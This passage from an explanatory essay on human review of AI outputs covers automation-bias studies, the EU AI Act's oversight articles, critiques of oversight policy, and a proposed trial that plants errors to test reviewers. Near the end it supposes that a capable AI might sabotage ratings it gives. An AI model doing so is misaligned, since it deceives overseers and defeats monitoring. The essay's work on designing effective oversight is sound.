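After hours of paid research, people were thus no more accurate than GPT-4, which scored 75%. The list didn't help either. Among the first 67 people to finish, those who had it did slightly but significantly worse. The other 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer, did equally well with and without it. Specialists judged only about 40% of the list's points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

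More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among those paid for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Someone who finds that three of the AI's four claims are true may come to trust its conclusion, even though the correct answer depends on the fourth.

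Another explanation is that the questions themselves were misleading. A source that misled GPT-4 could also mislead someone who never saw GPT-4's answer. Comparing how the ten people who worked without AI and the other participants did on the questions GPT-4 got wrong would help distinguish the two explanations. However, the group of ten is small and was not part of the random assignment.

Their scores are still suggestive. Two of the ten got 90% and 88% right, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers scored, and two others got only 50% and 58%. The 106 people's scores clustered tightly around 74%. Seeing the AI's answer may have raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong ones'. If so, an organisation with a few excellent reviewers should let them work out their own answers before they see the AI's.

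Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer isn't enough to keep their final judgment independent. Participants in both studies did this and still moved towards the AI. The hybrid confirmation tree uses the first judgment and doesn't let anyone revise it after seeing the AI's answer.

Jain and colleagues cite research on CriticGPT, an AI critic that points out possible faults in another model's work. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, and people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

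### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act leaves organisations some freedom over these choices, but it sets conditions for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

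- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias)
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Systems that identify people remotely, for instance by facial recognition, are subject to a stricter rule. The organisation using one may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

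The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same law weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and organisations now only have to take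 measures that support such understanding.

A reviewer who may only escalate can probably fit these rules if the specialist who receives the case can override the system in time. A non-expert who approves outputs alone does not fit them well, because Article 26 requires overseers to be competent. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires organisations to compare reviewed output with the AI's unreviewed output. An organisation could give its reviewers certificates, training and an override button and still get worse decisions than it would without review.

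The AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may do little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places too much of this duty on providers, when much of the bias comes from the work setting, and that courts and regulators will find awareness hard to enforce. One reason to share that doubt is that the physicians did worse when GPT-4o's advice contained errors, even though they had completed 20 hours of AI training.

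### When a reviewer makes a flawed system look safe

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require (Green, 2022). The requirement then does harm, because it makes an untrustworthy algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when something goes wrong. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he attributes this inability partly to overseers who "have many cases to review" and little time.

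Green would hold the institution accountable for the system. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision. The need for accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but a poor reason to choose the clerk who sees 200 cases a day. Blaming the clerk for errors they had no real chance of catching doesn't make the system safer. The manager who chose the system, set the workload and could have tested the review had far more control over the result.

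A stronger reply is that people must be able to contest a decision. Someone refused a benefit needs to be able to reach a person who will listen to new facts and can reverse the refusal. Human judgment is most likely to help here, because the reviewer has information the AI lacked. But this only requires a person to hear objections after the decision, not to approve every output beforehand. Appeals miss people who don't know they can object, and almost nobody appeals a mistake in their own favour, so an organisation would still need to check a random sample of decisions.

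Legitimacy doesn't depend on accuracy. Many people believe that only a human should decide to jail someone or take a child into care, even if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. A society can reasonably accept somewhat worse predictions to keep a human in charge of such decisions, but the trade is honest only if that person really decides. A judge who approves every recommendation after ten seconds isn't giving the public a human decision, or the accuracy of a tested system.

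Jain and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved when the output will train or monitor other AI systems. People's values change, and an AI can't work out what they want in an entirely new situation without asking them. A capable AI might also sabotage the ratings it gives, whereas societies have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. These arguments support keeping some human judgment independent of AI more than they support having a rater who reads the AI's verdict and agrees with it.

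Green's proposal and these replies are largely compatible. An organisation can value accountability, appeals and human decisions and still owe the public evidence that its reviewers do what it says they do.

### A trial that a deployer can run

An organisation can collect that evidence by taking 1,000 recent outputs and sending each of them through three arms:

1. Nobody changes the output.
2. A reviewer may edit it.
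3. A reviewer may only stop it or escalate it to a specialist.

The organisation should randomly assign each reviewer to either the second or the third arm and give them their usual workload and time. It needs a group working without AI only if it is still deciding whether to use AI.

Experts then grade the results without knowing which arm they came from. To find the effect on accuracy, they need to grade only the outputs that a reviewer changed or flagged, together with the originals, because an output that nobody altered is equally good in every arm. They grade these in random order, with no corrections visible.

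As in the break-even rule, the change in accuracy is the share of outputs repaired minus the share spoiled. If reviewers repair 21 of the 1,000 outputs and spoil 48, accuracy falls by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The margin is wider if a few people make most of the bad changes, so the trial should include as many reviewers as possible.

A sample of this size would contain only about one severe error, too few to measure how often reviewers stop them. The organisation therefore has to plant some, as developers mix gold items into raters' work. Specialists should write them to resemble the failures they fear most. Planting them at a high rate would put reviewers on alert, so it is better to hide 60 among several thousand routine outputs in each review arm. A final check must remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before the outputs reach a customer. If reviewers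 stop 36 of the 60, the true rate at which they stop such errors is probably between 48% and 72%.

The organisation should write down how it will act on the results before it sees them, including how much weight it gives to each kind of error, false alarm and hour of work. Otherwise a manager who likes the current process can find a reason to keep it whatever the results are.

| Result | Action |
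|---|---|
| Reviewers repair more than they spoil, by enough to pay for their time | Let them keep editing |
| They spoil more than they repair, but stopping severe errors lowers the total cost | Let them stop or escalate, but not edit |
| They help only with certain kinds of case | Send them only those cases |
| They neither raise accuracy nor stop enough severe errors | Drop the review, or replace the reviewers if the law requires one |

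The trial can't show how common severe errors are or how much harm they do, and the decision may depend on both. It therefore helps to report the threshold at which the decision would change. In the drug-dose example, editing is worthwhile if a severe error does more than 45 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Hospital staff can agree that a death exceeds that threshold without settling on an exact figure. A firm checking product descriptions might find that none of its errors comes near it.

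The result holds only for the model and reviewers in the trial. What helps can also change with practice, as it did for Jain and colleagues' raters. An organisation should repeat at least a smaller version of the trial whenever it changes the model, and keep planting a few severe errors between trials.
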